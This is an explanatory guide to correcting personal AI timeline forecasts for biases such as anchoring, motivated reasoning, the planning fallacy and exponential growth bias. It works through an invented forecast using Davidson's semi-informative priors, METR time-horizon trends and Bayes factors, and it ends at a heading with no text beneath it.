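# Correcting personal AI timeline forecasts for optimism, anchoring and motivated reasoning

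## Stating the forecast and the direction of the suspected bias

An AI timeline forecast gives the probability that a defined achievement in artificial intelligence will have happened by each of several dates. People use these forecasts to choose careers, set research budgets and decide how soon to prepare for the technology. Nobody can check most of them yet because the events are in the future, and the evidence leaves a lot of room for judgment. Hope, fear, a salary or the last number the forecaster heard may influence that judgment. A correction is a deliberate change to a stated forecast to offset a suspected error of this kind. It requires a forecast complete enough to change and a view on whether the suspected error makes the forecast too early or too late.

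### The forecast

The milestone is the achievement whose date is being forecast, and its definition matters more than its label. In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He separately forecasts the gap between AI being able to do those jobs and AI actually doing even half of them, and thinks it as likely as not that the gap will exceed ten years. A reader who takes "AGI by 2034" to mean that AI will be doing half of all knowledge work by 2034 is therefore misreading his forecast by about a decade.

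Other definitions of AGI are too strict in some ways and too loose in others. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes the definition on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, on both counts. That definition includes robotics, which makes it harder to meet than one limited to remote office work. But it doesn't require the ability to carry out long projects, so an AI could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

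Alexander's three dates and three probabilities make a usable forecast. The date at 50% is his median, the date by which he thinks arrival is as likely as not. People often confuse it with the most likely single year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. 2027 was roughly its authors' most likely year, but their medians were later. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the group objected that several newspapers had compared that old most likely year with a new figure based on medians, which exaggerates the change of mind. The group conceded that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

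An invented forecaster will serve as the worked example from here on. The milestone is an AI that can replace all of a company's programmers. At the end of 2026 the forecaster gives it 20% by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2030 and 80% by the end of 2042. A smooth curve through those points fills in the dates between them:

| By the end of | Years of waiting | Probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
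| 2027 | 1 | 20% | 1 to 4 |
| 2028 | 2 | 34% | about 1 to 2 |
| 2030 | 4 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 2034 | 8 | 66% | about 2 to 1 |
| 2042 | 16 | 80% | 4 to 1 |

Statisticians call this curve log-normal. The uncertainty is symmetric in multiples of the median rather than in years, so the wait is as likely to be less than a quarter of the median as more than four times the median. Two numbers define the curve. The median wait is 4 years, and the log standard deviation, which measures how wide the uncertainty is, is 1.647. The second number follows from the forecaster's 20% probability that the wait is less than a quarter of the median. On a bell curve, 20% of the probability lies more than 0.842 standard deviations below the middle. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so one standard deviation is 1.386 divided by 0.842. This corresponds to multiplying or dividing the wait by about 5.2, so roughly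 two-thirds of the probability falls between 4 ÷ 5.2 years and 4 × 5.2 years, or from about nine months to about 21 years.

The curve's most likely single year is 2027, although the forecaster gives only a 20% chance that the milestone arrives by then. The average wait is about 15.5 years, nearly four times the median, because a small chance of a very long wait pulls the average up. "The expected date" could therefore mean 2027 (the most likely year), 2030 (the median) or 2042 (the average), and the median is safer to quote. The curve also assumes that the milestone will eventually arrive, with about a 4% chance that it comes after this century.

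### Odds, evidence and error

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4. They are useful because a forecaster can update them on new evidence by multiplication. The prior is the set of probabilities a forecaster starts from before weighing a given piece of evidence, such as the 20% above before a new AI model comes out. Suppose the model completes a large software project unaided, and the forecaster judges this three times as likely if the milestone will arrive by the end of 2027 as it would be otherwise. The odds are then multiplied by 3, which is called the Bayes factor of the evidence. Odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4, which is a probability of 43%.

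Forecasts go wrong through noise and bias, and a correction can address only bias. Noise is random scatter. If a person predicts 2028, 2032, 2029 and 2031 for the same milestone on four different days, their forecasts are noisy, and averaging them helps. Bias is error that tends in one direction. If the same person's answers tend to be three years too early, the average of a hundred of them will still be about three years too early.

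Even people who think about AI timelines a great deal can give noisy forecasts. In the comments on a forum copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one commenter placed their medians between those of two well-known forecasters. The commenter then rechecked the numbers, withdrew the statement, and added that their views "aren't that stable on reflection". Someone who read only the first comment might have corrected for a bias that didn't exist.

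### Two meanings of "optimistic"

Forecasts that err toward early dates are usually called "optimistic", which is a poor word for them because it is ambiguous. To an engineer, an optimistic schedule is a fast one, but to someone who fears AI, an optimistic forecast is one in which things turn out well, which may well mean slower progress. The eWeek article *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) uses both senses when it calls the *AI 2027* date "too optimistic. Or, pessimistic, if you just so happen to enjoy the human race."

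Research on timelines mostly uses the engineer's sense. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* calls people "optimistic" if they expect human-level AI soon and "pessimistic" if they expect it late. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* is more explicit, describing conference-goers as probably selected for being optimistic "about the timing". Survey reports use the word in both senses, and which group ranks as more optimistic can depend on the sense. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a survey in which the general public was somewhat more optimistic about rapid progress than superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over twenty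 years, against 42.0% of the public. These findings are compatible because the first is about the speed of progress and the second is about its effects.

This ambiguity makes a correction unusable because it leaves the direction unclear. Told to "correct for two years of optimism", two careful people could move the invented forecaster's median in opposite directions, one to the end of 2032 and the other to the end of 2028. "Earlier" and "later", the words Alexander already uses to sort his arguments, avoid this because they describe timing without implying whether it is good news. An early-leaning prior, bias or correction moves the milestone's forecast date closer, and a late-leaning one moves it further away.

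### Which way the usual suspects push

Four biases come up again and again in discussions of AI dates, and they do not all push the same way.

- Anchoring is staying too close to a number one has just seen or previously stated. It pulls toward that number, so its direction depends on whether the number is earlier or later than the evidence warrants.
- Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants or is rewarded for. The usual charge is that it makes dates earlier among people who sell AI, though a person who dreads the technology may find reasons for later ones.
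- The planning fallacy is underestimating how long one's own project will take, despite knowing that similar projects ran late. It pushes earlier.
- Exponential growth bias is underestimating how fast a steadily doubling quantity grows. It pushes later: something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, while a person who pictures the first year's gain repeating expects elevenfold.

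Naming a possible bias does not show that it has affected a forecast. A reader's comment under *The case for AGI by 2030* calls company heads "outrageously motivated" to state short timelines. That may be true, but the commenter doesn't measure how much this motive changes what they say. AI Impacts lists wishful thinking, the planning fallacy and self-serving bias as possible causes of early dates among AI researchers, but does not estimate the size of any of them. Someone outside the AI companies has no project to plan, so the planning fallacy would affect their forecast mainly through the developers' own schedules. A forecaster may also have several biases at once, such as relying on a developer's optimistic schedule while underestimating exponential growth, in which case the direction of the net error is unknown.

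### Which number the correction changes

A person can hold three different forecasts for the same milestone without contradicting themselves. The first is a model output, calculated explicitly from inputs the person chose. The second is the person's own view, which also allows for whatever the calculation leaves out. The third is their view after deferring, which also gives weight to the differing views of other informed people. The wiki entry *Independent impression* gives Gregory Lewis's names for the last two: "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

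Model outputs are especially easy to mistake for their creators' own forecasts. A model from the research group Epoch AI gave a median of 2036 for transformative AI with its default inputs. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* points out that those inputs extrapolated historical trends and did not represent the staff's considered view. Anyone who quotes 2036 as what Epoch believed has the wrong number even before considering bias.

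A forecaster can also think his model's date is too early for one milestone and too late for another. In January 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave his own medians for two milestones. The first was AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding, and his median was about a year and a half later than his model's. The second was AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median for that was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because he thought the model ignored the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. A critic who knew only that Lifland thought his model's date for the first milestone was too early might move the date for the second later, when Lifland would move it earlier.

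His colleague Brendan Halstead made a different kind of adjustment in the group's second-quarter update. The model gave the coding milestone a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. Both figures felt too confident to him, so he lowered them to 60% and 80%. Each cut is about ten percentage points, but the odds fell more for 2035, from about 9:1 to 4:1, than for 2030, from 7:3 to 3:2.

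Deference can affect a forecast before the calculation runs. In the same update, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had to choose a doubling time for the speed-up that AI gives programmers. Staff surveys at the AI company Anthropic, after an adjustment, suggested about three and a half months. He chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, according to the AI Futures Project. His model's output therefore already reflects other people's opinions, and adjusting for deference later would count some of them twice.

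The same double counting can happen to the invented forecaster. Suppose a model gives a median of mid-2029, and the forecaster has moved it to the end of 2030 because the model leaves out ordinary delays. A friend who has seen only the model makes the same criticism and recommends adding eighteen months. Adding them to the model's median gives the forecaster's existing date, but adding them to that date gives mid-2032 and counts the delays twice. The forecaster must therefore state which number a correction changes. In the worked example, it is the forecaster's own view before any deferring.

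Any conditions on the forecast need to be stated with the same care. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what happens if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, and it acknowledges that its earlier documents were unclear about this. Moving those dates later to allow for government intervention would change the question rather than correct a bias. The invented forecast has no such condition and is about what will actually happen.

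### How far apart the forecasts of 2026 lie

Published medians differ by decades. The early end of the range below comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The middle figure comes from AI Impacts' survey of 1,580 AI researchers, as summarised in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The researchers answered in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026.

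| Who | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project) | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work | mid-2028 |
| Lifland (AI Futures Project) | The same | mid-2030 |
| AI researchers (Portfolio) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
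| AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

These are different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Its dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Multiplying by that 80% to remove the assumption lowers the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 to about 40% and moves their median to somewhere in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because group medians from separate questions may not combine exactly this way.

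Under a looser definition, the date can even be in the past. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers in which 22.3% said that AGI, defined as a system at the level of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, already exists. The sample is small, but that answer is hardly compatible with the Institute's definition.

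Definitions still do not explain all of the difference between forecasts. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, describes the project's 2025 survey, in which participants gave a median of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. Only months before, the AI researchers had given 2042 for similar wording, although "cognitive" excludes physical work. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that substantial disagreement remains when definitions and information are the same, even among people with similar training in the same organisation.

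Individual experts are also uncertain about their own forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all its questions about AI, roughly half of the total variation came from uncertainty within each expert's forecast and half from disagreement between experts. The invented forecaster's date of end-2030 is close to Lifland's date for a similar milestone and about twenty years earlier than the date the Institute's experts gave for a much harder one. Neither comparison is evidence of bias on its own.

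## Building a late-leaning and an early-leaning starting estimate

The invented forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance by the end of 2030. To judge whether bias has shifted that number, the forecaster needs an estimate of what it would have been otherwise, and the methods for making that estimate disagree badly. Someone who uses only one method may unknowingly choose the one that supports their existing view. It is safer to make two starting estimates, one with a method that tends to give late dates and one with a method that tends to give early dates, and to write both down before correcting anything. The forecaster can then ask how much evidence it would take to move each estimate to 50%.

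The two methods should draw on different information, or they will share the same errors. In a review largely drafted by language models under their direction, Sarma and colleagues point out that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates. They think this agreement strengthens the signal, but note that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to check any of these methods against. The early-leaning method below relies almost entirely on what AI systems can do, which the late-leaning method ignores completely.

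### Seventy years without success

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) treats each calendar year of AI research as a trial that might have produced AGI but did not. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and has since heard only once a year how much effort is going into AI and whether AGI exists yet. He then asks what that person would believe. In this model, every year has the same unknown chance of success, as Epoch AI explains in a visual guide to the report.

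Davidson starts from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event from past outcomes. The rule assumes complete ignorance, so it gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. This is absurd for AI, because it implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson therefore keeps the method but replaces the 50% with a much smaller first-year chance, 1/N.

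Each failure then lowers the estimate. In the simplest version, the chance of success in the next year after n failed years is 1/(N + n), so the chance of another failure is (N + n − 1)/(N + n). A year later there is one more failure to count, and the chance of failing again is (N + n)/(N + n + 1). To get the chance of failing for m years in a row, one multiplies m such fractions, and each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it:

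(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + m − 2)/(N + n + m − 1) = (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1)

Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of success within m more years:

m/(N + n + m − 1)

From 1956 to 2026 there are 70 failed years, so n = 70.

| First-year chance | By the end of 2030 (m = 4) | By the end of 2036 (m = 10) | Median wait from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3% | 5.6% | 169 years |
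| 1 in 300 | 1.1% | 2.6% | 369 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1,069 years |

In this model, past failures lower the chance of human-level AI only slightly, so they give little support to the common argument that it cannot be close because researchers have promised it since the 1950s and failed every time. If the first-year chance is 1 in N and N is 300, seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 370. Davidson counted 64 failed years up to 2020 and found a 4.2% chance (16/379) of success in the sixteen years to 2036. The chance for the ten years from 2026 to 2036 is 2.6% (10/379), and the whole drop comes from having fewer years left. The low probabilities come mainly from N, which reflects how hard a person thought AGI would be before anyone had tried.

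Davidson prefers values of N between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his central choice, but he calls his arguments for N fairly weak. He finds it most informative to compare AGI with other ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. He lists eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out failures, and a cautious estimate that allows for them is a 25% chance of success within a century of effort, which corresponds to N = 300. He also looks at mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians resolve roughly 1 in 170 a year, but he doubts that proving a conjecture has much in common with building AGI.

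Davidson varied the other inputs too. Making the estimate respond faster to failure lowers the 4.2% to 3.6%. Starting the count in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, raises it to 4.8%. Changing the definition of a trial has a larger effect. The chance by 2036 rises from about 4% to 8% if a trial is a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI, and to 15% if it is a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used to develop the largest systems. Both quantities were growing fast, so the coming years contained more trials than the same number of past years. Davidson combined these versions, kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. He also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had still not arrived by 2025.

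Davidson's method leaves out what AI systems have achieved, what experts believe and how much computing power AGI might need, which his colleague Ajeya Cotra was estimating separately. In 2021 he thought that ignoring what AI had achieved made his near-term figures too high, because AI was then far from able to write a novel or run a company. For software, that omission now makes them too low.

The invented forecaster is predicting a different milestone from the formula's, so the formula's result has to be adjusted. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100, the formula gives 2.3% by the end of 2030. In Davidson's table for that first-year chance, counting computing power instead of years raises the 2036 figure from 9% to 22%, or about two and a half times. Multiplying 2.3% by the same factor gives nearly 6%. Replacing a company's programmers is also easier than matching humans at virtually everything,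 so the forecaster rounds up generously to a late-leaning starting estimate of 10%. This last increase is a judgment about how much easier programming is and has no basis in the formula.

### Late projects, and other people's late projects

The planning fallacy is a second argument for later dates. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 55. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could, they predicted 49 days on average, which was still too early. Only about 30% finished by the date they had called most likely.

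The students thought mostly about their plans and hardly at all about how earlier assignments had gone. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, recommends starting from past projects instead. The planner finds a group of similar finished projects, looks at how far each one overran, and adds enough to the new plan to cover a chosen share of those overruns. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), he reports average cost overruns of 45% for rail and 20% for roads. A British rail project would need 40% added to its budget to have an even chance of staying within the larger budget, and 57% to cut the risk of an overrun to one in five.

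Those figures are about money and railways, but software projects are closer to AI development. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier (2011) examined 1,471 information-technology projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%. The danger lies in the worst cases, since one project in six cost about three times its budget and ran almost 70% over schedule.

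The invented forecaster is predicting other people's work, and the psychologists tested this kind of prediction in their fifth study. Observers expected other people's work to take longer than it did, the opposite of the planning fallacy, and made more use of what they knew about past performance. An outsider who adds time to an AI forecast to correct for the planning fallacy may therefore be correcting an error that only insiders make, and making a forecast that was already too late even later. The tasks were students' assignments, which are very different from AI research, but anyone who wants to apply the planning fallacy to outsiders needs evidence that outsiders make the same error.

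The exception is an outsider who relies on a developer's schedule. If an AI company announces that it will reach the milestone by the end of 2028, two years away, and then overruns by as much as the worst sixth of the software projects, the system will arrive in the spring of 2030. A forecaster who copied the company's date should move it later. One whose median is already the end of 2030 has allowed for a longer delay and would need some other reason to go later. Overrun figures also come from projects that people know how to finish, so Davidson's model is the better guide if the obstacle is a discovery that nobody has made.

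### Extending the time-horizon trend

Davidson concedes that his approach is of little use when people can measure progress toward a goal and extend the trend, as with the number of transistors on a chip. Programming now has a candidate for such a measure. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to the models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. This measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the AI usually finishes them much faster. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts the horizon at about 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT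 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

Employers want work they can count on more than half the time, so the extrapolation uses the 80% horizon, which is much shorter than the 50% horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the two have grown at very similar rates, so the forecaster can use one doubling time for both. In May 2026 the 80% horizon was about 3 hours. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, or 667 times as long, so the horizon has about 9.4 doublings to go. At four months each, they take 37.5 months and end in mid-2029. At seven months each, they take nearly five and a half years and end in late 2031.

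The estimate can use a threshold other than a work-year. Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had required an 80% horizon of three years before he would expect AI to replace a company's programmers. In early 2026 he lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The table gives both.

| Doubling time | 80% horizon of one work-year | 80% horizon of three work-years |
|---|---|---|
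| 4 months | mid-2029 | early 2030 |
| 131 days | autumn 2029 | spring 2030 |
| 165 days | summer 2030 | spring 2031 |
| 7 months | late 2031 | autumn 2032 |

The two middle rows, both estimates of the doubling time since 2023, show how much the forecast depends on measurement details. The first set of tasks gave 165 days. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons with a larger set in January, the result was 131 days. That revision alone makes the projected date of a one-year horizon more than ten months earlier.

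### How far to trust the trend

METR's numbers are imprecise, but this shifts the final date only modestly. Lee notes that the range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and one of METR's researchers called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable on its current tasks, because the best models now solve some of the hardest ones. As the tasks run out, choices made in the analysis matter more. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a single modelling mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. But if the starting point of 3 hours is wrong by a factor of two, the final date moves by only one doubling, or four to seven months. A 20% error moves it by one or two months. An error in the doubling time matters much more because it applies to each of the 9.4 doublings.

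So the speed deserves most of the attention. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. The figures Lee quotes suggest that time horizons kept growing fast after that easy stretch. If most of the fast growth had happened within it, the trend would be about to slow. OpenAI's o1 was already at 40 minutes in December 2024, and getting from there to 12 hours in fourteen months means doubling about every three and a half months. Even at the bottom of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, the doubling time would be about five months.

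There are other reasons to expect a slowdown. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about ten times a year, up from about three times before 2024, and attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. Companies could increase spending on this training very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but they cannot once it is a large part, so the author expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the slow pace is already visible outside the tests. He writes that from June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI at 80% reliability grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. This is the most direct evidence against the early dates, but it covers only a few months at one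 company and depends on which tasks the staff choose to hand over.

Even a horizon of one work-year might not be enough to replace programmers. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR times people who have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new freelancer than for an experienced employee. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that the tasks involve no coordination with others and seldom penalize mistakes, and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. The averages also hide large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third and always failed another third. Such consistent failures would be a problem for a company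 that wanted to replace all its programmers.

METR has tried to cover some of this missing work. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. The horizons there also grew exponentially, but their lengths were very different. That difference matters a good deal for forecasts of AGI and less for a milestone about programmers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a further round of METR's tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes longer and more open-ended tasks, on which the models did less well than at coding. METR's staff had asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the results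 useful. This is some evidence that AI is further behind on deciding what is worth building, which is part of a good programmer's job.

The horizon must double at least every six months to reach a work-year by the end of 2030. Recent doublings have been faster than that, but the arguments for a slowdown are serious, so the invented forecaster gives the horizon a 60% chance of getting there. If it does, the forecaster puts the chance that companies could then do without programmers at two-thirds. Two-thirds of 60% gives an early-leaning starting estimate of 40%. Including the chance that AI replaces programmers with a shorter horizon would raise the estimate somewhat.

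### Why doubling feels slower than it is

Many people find dates like 2029 implausible before they look at any of these objections. Exponential growth bias may be part of the reason, and it is the main psychological argument for earlier dates. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked them to predict intuitively what it would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index would pass 20,000. In experiments of this kind, it was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the right answer. Showing the series as a graph or explaining exponential growth first did not eliminate the error, and people with everyday experience of growth processes did no better.

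The same mistake with time horizons would produce an enormous error. Suppose the 80% horizon has just grown from an hour and a half to 3 hours in four months. Someone who expects it to grow by another hour and a half every four months will conclude that it will take more than 400 years to reach a work-year. If it keeps doubling every four months, it will take about three years.

But the experiment had a right answer because its pattern was designed to continue, and the trend in AI progress might not continue. Someone who expects the doublings to stop may be wrong about reinforcement learning or budgets, but they haven't made an arithmetic error. The bias better explains a forecast made by feel. It doesn't affect someone who counted the doublings, as the forecaster above did, so moving the 40% earlier to offset it would correct for an error that the calculation doesn't contain.

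### From the starting estimates to 50%

The forecaster now has two estimates, 10% and 40%, of the probability that the milestone will be reached by the end of 2030. Suppose that early in 2027 several companies report that AI has maintained a large product for three months without a programmer's help. The forecaster gives these reports a Bayes factor of 3.

| Starting estimate | Starting odds | Odds after a factor of 3 | New probability | Factor needed to reach 50% |
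|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (late-leaning) | 1 to 9 | 1 to 3 | 25% | 9 |
| 40% (early-leaning) | 2 to 3 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 1.5 |

After the same reports, one person is doubtful and another is fairly confident, and neither has made a mistake in handling them. The odds in the second row are six times those in the first, both before and after the reports. Two people who keep arguing about the latest AI model may be disagreeing about their starting estimates.

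The last column shows how much evidence the forecaster's stated 50% requires. Anyone who starts from 10% has to name evidence that multiplies the odds by 9. Two reports that each multiply the odds by 3 would be enough, but only if they are independent, and two companies praising the same AI model are closer to one report than to two. For someone who starts from 40%, weak evidence is enough, because the odds only need to rise by a factor of 1.5. The stated forecast is therefore much easier to defend for someone who trusts the time-horizon trend than for someone who starts from seventy years of failure.

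One objection to using the same factor in both rows is that a starting estimate may already include some of the evidence. Davidson's method excludes what AI can do, so a report about an AI maintaining software is new information, and the full factor of 3 is fair. The 40% estimate from the trend already assumes that AI will manage longer and longer programming tasks, so a report that AI has done so is mostly expected, and only the surprising part should count. If that part is worth a factor of 1.2, the 40% rises to 44% instead of 67%.

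Experienced forecasters face the same difficulty. When the AI Futures Project revised its dates in early 2026, it added Claude Opus 4.6's horizon to the data it uses to estimate the doubling time, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate from five and a half months to four. He also lowered the horizon he required from three years to one because he found the same model so impressive. The first change removes about sixteen months from a simple extrapolation to three work-years like the one above, and the second removes another six. If the test results were what impressed him, he counted the same evidence twice, but he may have been responding to the model being more useful in practice than those results suggest.

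Evidence that the trend leaves out can also lower the early-leaning estimate. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI are about real work, which METR's tasks do not include. If the forecaster thinks these figures are twice as likely if the milestone comes after 2030 as they are if it comes sooner, the odds fall from 2:3 to 1:3, and the probability from 40% to 25%. But the forecaster had already lowered the estimate for a possible slowdown, and if Naam's figures were among the reasons for that, they should not be counted again.

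## Checking for wishes, fears and incentives

The forecaster's stated 50% is higher than both starting estimates. The forecaster may have good evidence that neither method uses, or may have wanted an early date, feared one, or profited from predicting one. Suppose the forecaster is a programmer who also writes a paid newsletter about AI. An early arrival would threaten the programming job, but predicting one helps the newsletter, so a critic could allege bias in either direction.

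### How a wish changes a conclusion

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people want to think of themselves as objective, so they adopt the conclusion they want only if they can find a case for it that would persuade an impartial observer. But the wish affects their search for that case by changing which memories come to mind, which rules of thumb seem to apply and how much evidence seems enough. Another psychologist, Thomas Gilovich, described people as asking "Can I believe this?" about a welcome claim, so one decent argument is enough to convince them. They ask "Must I believe this?" about an unwelcome claim and reject it if they find one decent objection.

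Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992) that people check an unwelcome result for longer than a welcome one. Students tested their saliva with a strip of paper that they were told could change colour, though it never did. Some believed that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they lacked a useful enzyme. Those who thought it was bad news waited longer before accepting the result, and more of them repeated the test.

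A search like this can distort a forecast even if every step is sound. Suppose a forecaster has four pieces of evidence for an early date, each multiplying the odds by 1.5, and four for a late date, each dividing them by 1.5. These cancel out, leaving the probability of an early date at 50%. Close inspection would discredit two pieces on each side, but a forecaster who hopes for an early date inspects only the late evidence. They correctly throw out two pieces, so anyone checking those rejections would find no mistake. The odds of an early date become 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%.

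### How far wishes move probabilities

The size of the effect depends heavily on the kind of prediction people are asked to make. In a classic experiment, participants are told what share of a deck of cards is marked, then predict whether the next card will be marked. They predict a marked card much more often when it would win them money than when it would lose them money. Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed this research in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007) and found the effect consistently in such yes-or-no predictions, but it was small or absent when people stated a probability. One explanation is that people who have to guess choose the outcome they want, even though their estimate of its probability hasn't changed. If so, a pundit who names a single year is more prone to wishful thinking than a forecaster who gives probabilities for several dates.

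In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (1995), Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu found little evidence that wanting an outcome makes people judge it more probable. In four experiments, people looked at a grid or a jar of beads in two colours and estimated the chance of drawing one of the colours at random. Their estimates were no higher when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money. In later experiments, people read stories about two rivals, such as parents fighting over custody of a child. Making one rival more deserving did not make readers think that rival more likely to win. A slight effect appeared only when the researchers promised readers a payment if a particular rival won.

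*Hope Over Experience* (2011), by Cade Massey, Joseph Simmons and David Armor, found that American football fans, by contrast, overestimated their favourite teams' chances. The researchers collected predictions in every week of the 2008 season. They rewarded accuracy and the fans saw the results every week, but the bias was as strong after four months as after four weeks. AI forecasting is more like predicting football than judging beads in a jar, because the evidence is open to interpretation and people care about the outcome. AI forecasters also don't get weekly results, although these did not reduce the fans' bias.

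Researchers have also tested whether people learn more from good news than from bad. Tali Sharot and colleagues had people estimate their own risk of misfortunes such as cancer, told them the average risk, and asked for a new estimate. They reported in *How Unrealistic Optimism is Maintained in the Face of Reality* (2011) that people revised their estimates more when the average was lower than their first estimate than when it was higher. Punit Shah and colleagues argued in *A Pessimistic View of Optimistic Belief Updating* (2016) that this pattern is a statistical artefact that even people who reasoned perfectly could produce.

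In an invented example, two people have healthy habits that halve their odds of an illness. One believes the average risk is 40% (odds of 2 to 3), and so estimates their own at 25% (odds of 1 to 3). The other believes the average is 60% and estimates their own risk at 43%. Both then learn that the average is 50% and correctly change their estimates to 33%. Both were wrong about the average by ten points, but the person who got good news moved by nearly ten points and the person who got bad news by only about eight. People with unhealthy habits would show the reverse, but for many illnesses a minority carries most of the risk, so most people's risk is below average.

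Shah and colleagues ran five experiments, analysed them in several ways and found no optimistic updating. They also argued that nobody had yet devised a reliable test for it. Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in *Optimistic Update Bias Holds Firm* (2017), which reported three tests in which the asymmetry survived. The dispute is not settled, but it affects how forecasters should check their own revisions. In the invented case, the bad news multiplied one person's odds by 1.5 and the good news divided the other's by 1.5, so the asymmetry in percentage points disappears when the changes are measured in odds. A forecaster who suspects that news suggesting an earlier date moves them more than news suggesting a later one should therefore compare the changes in odds.

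### Experiments about AI

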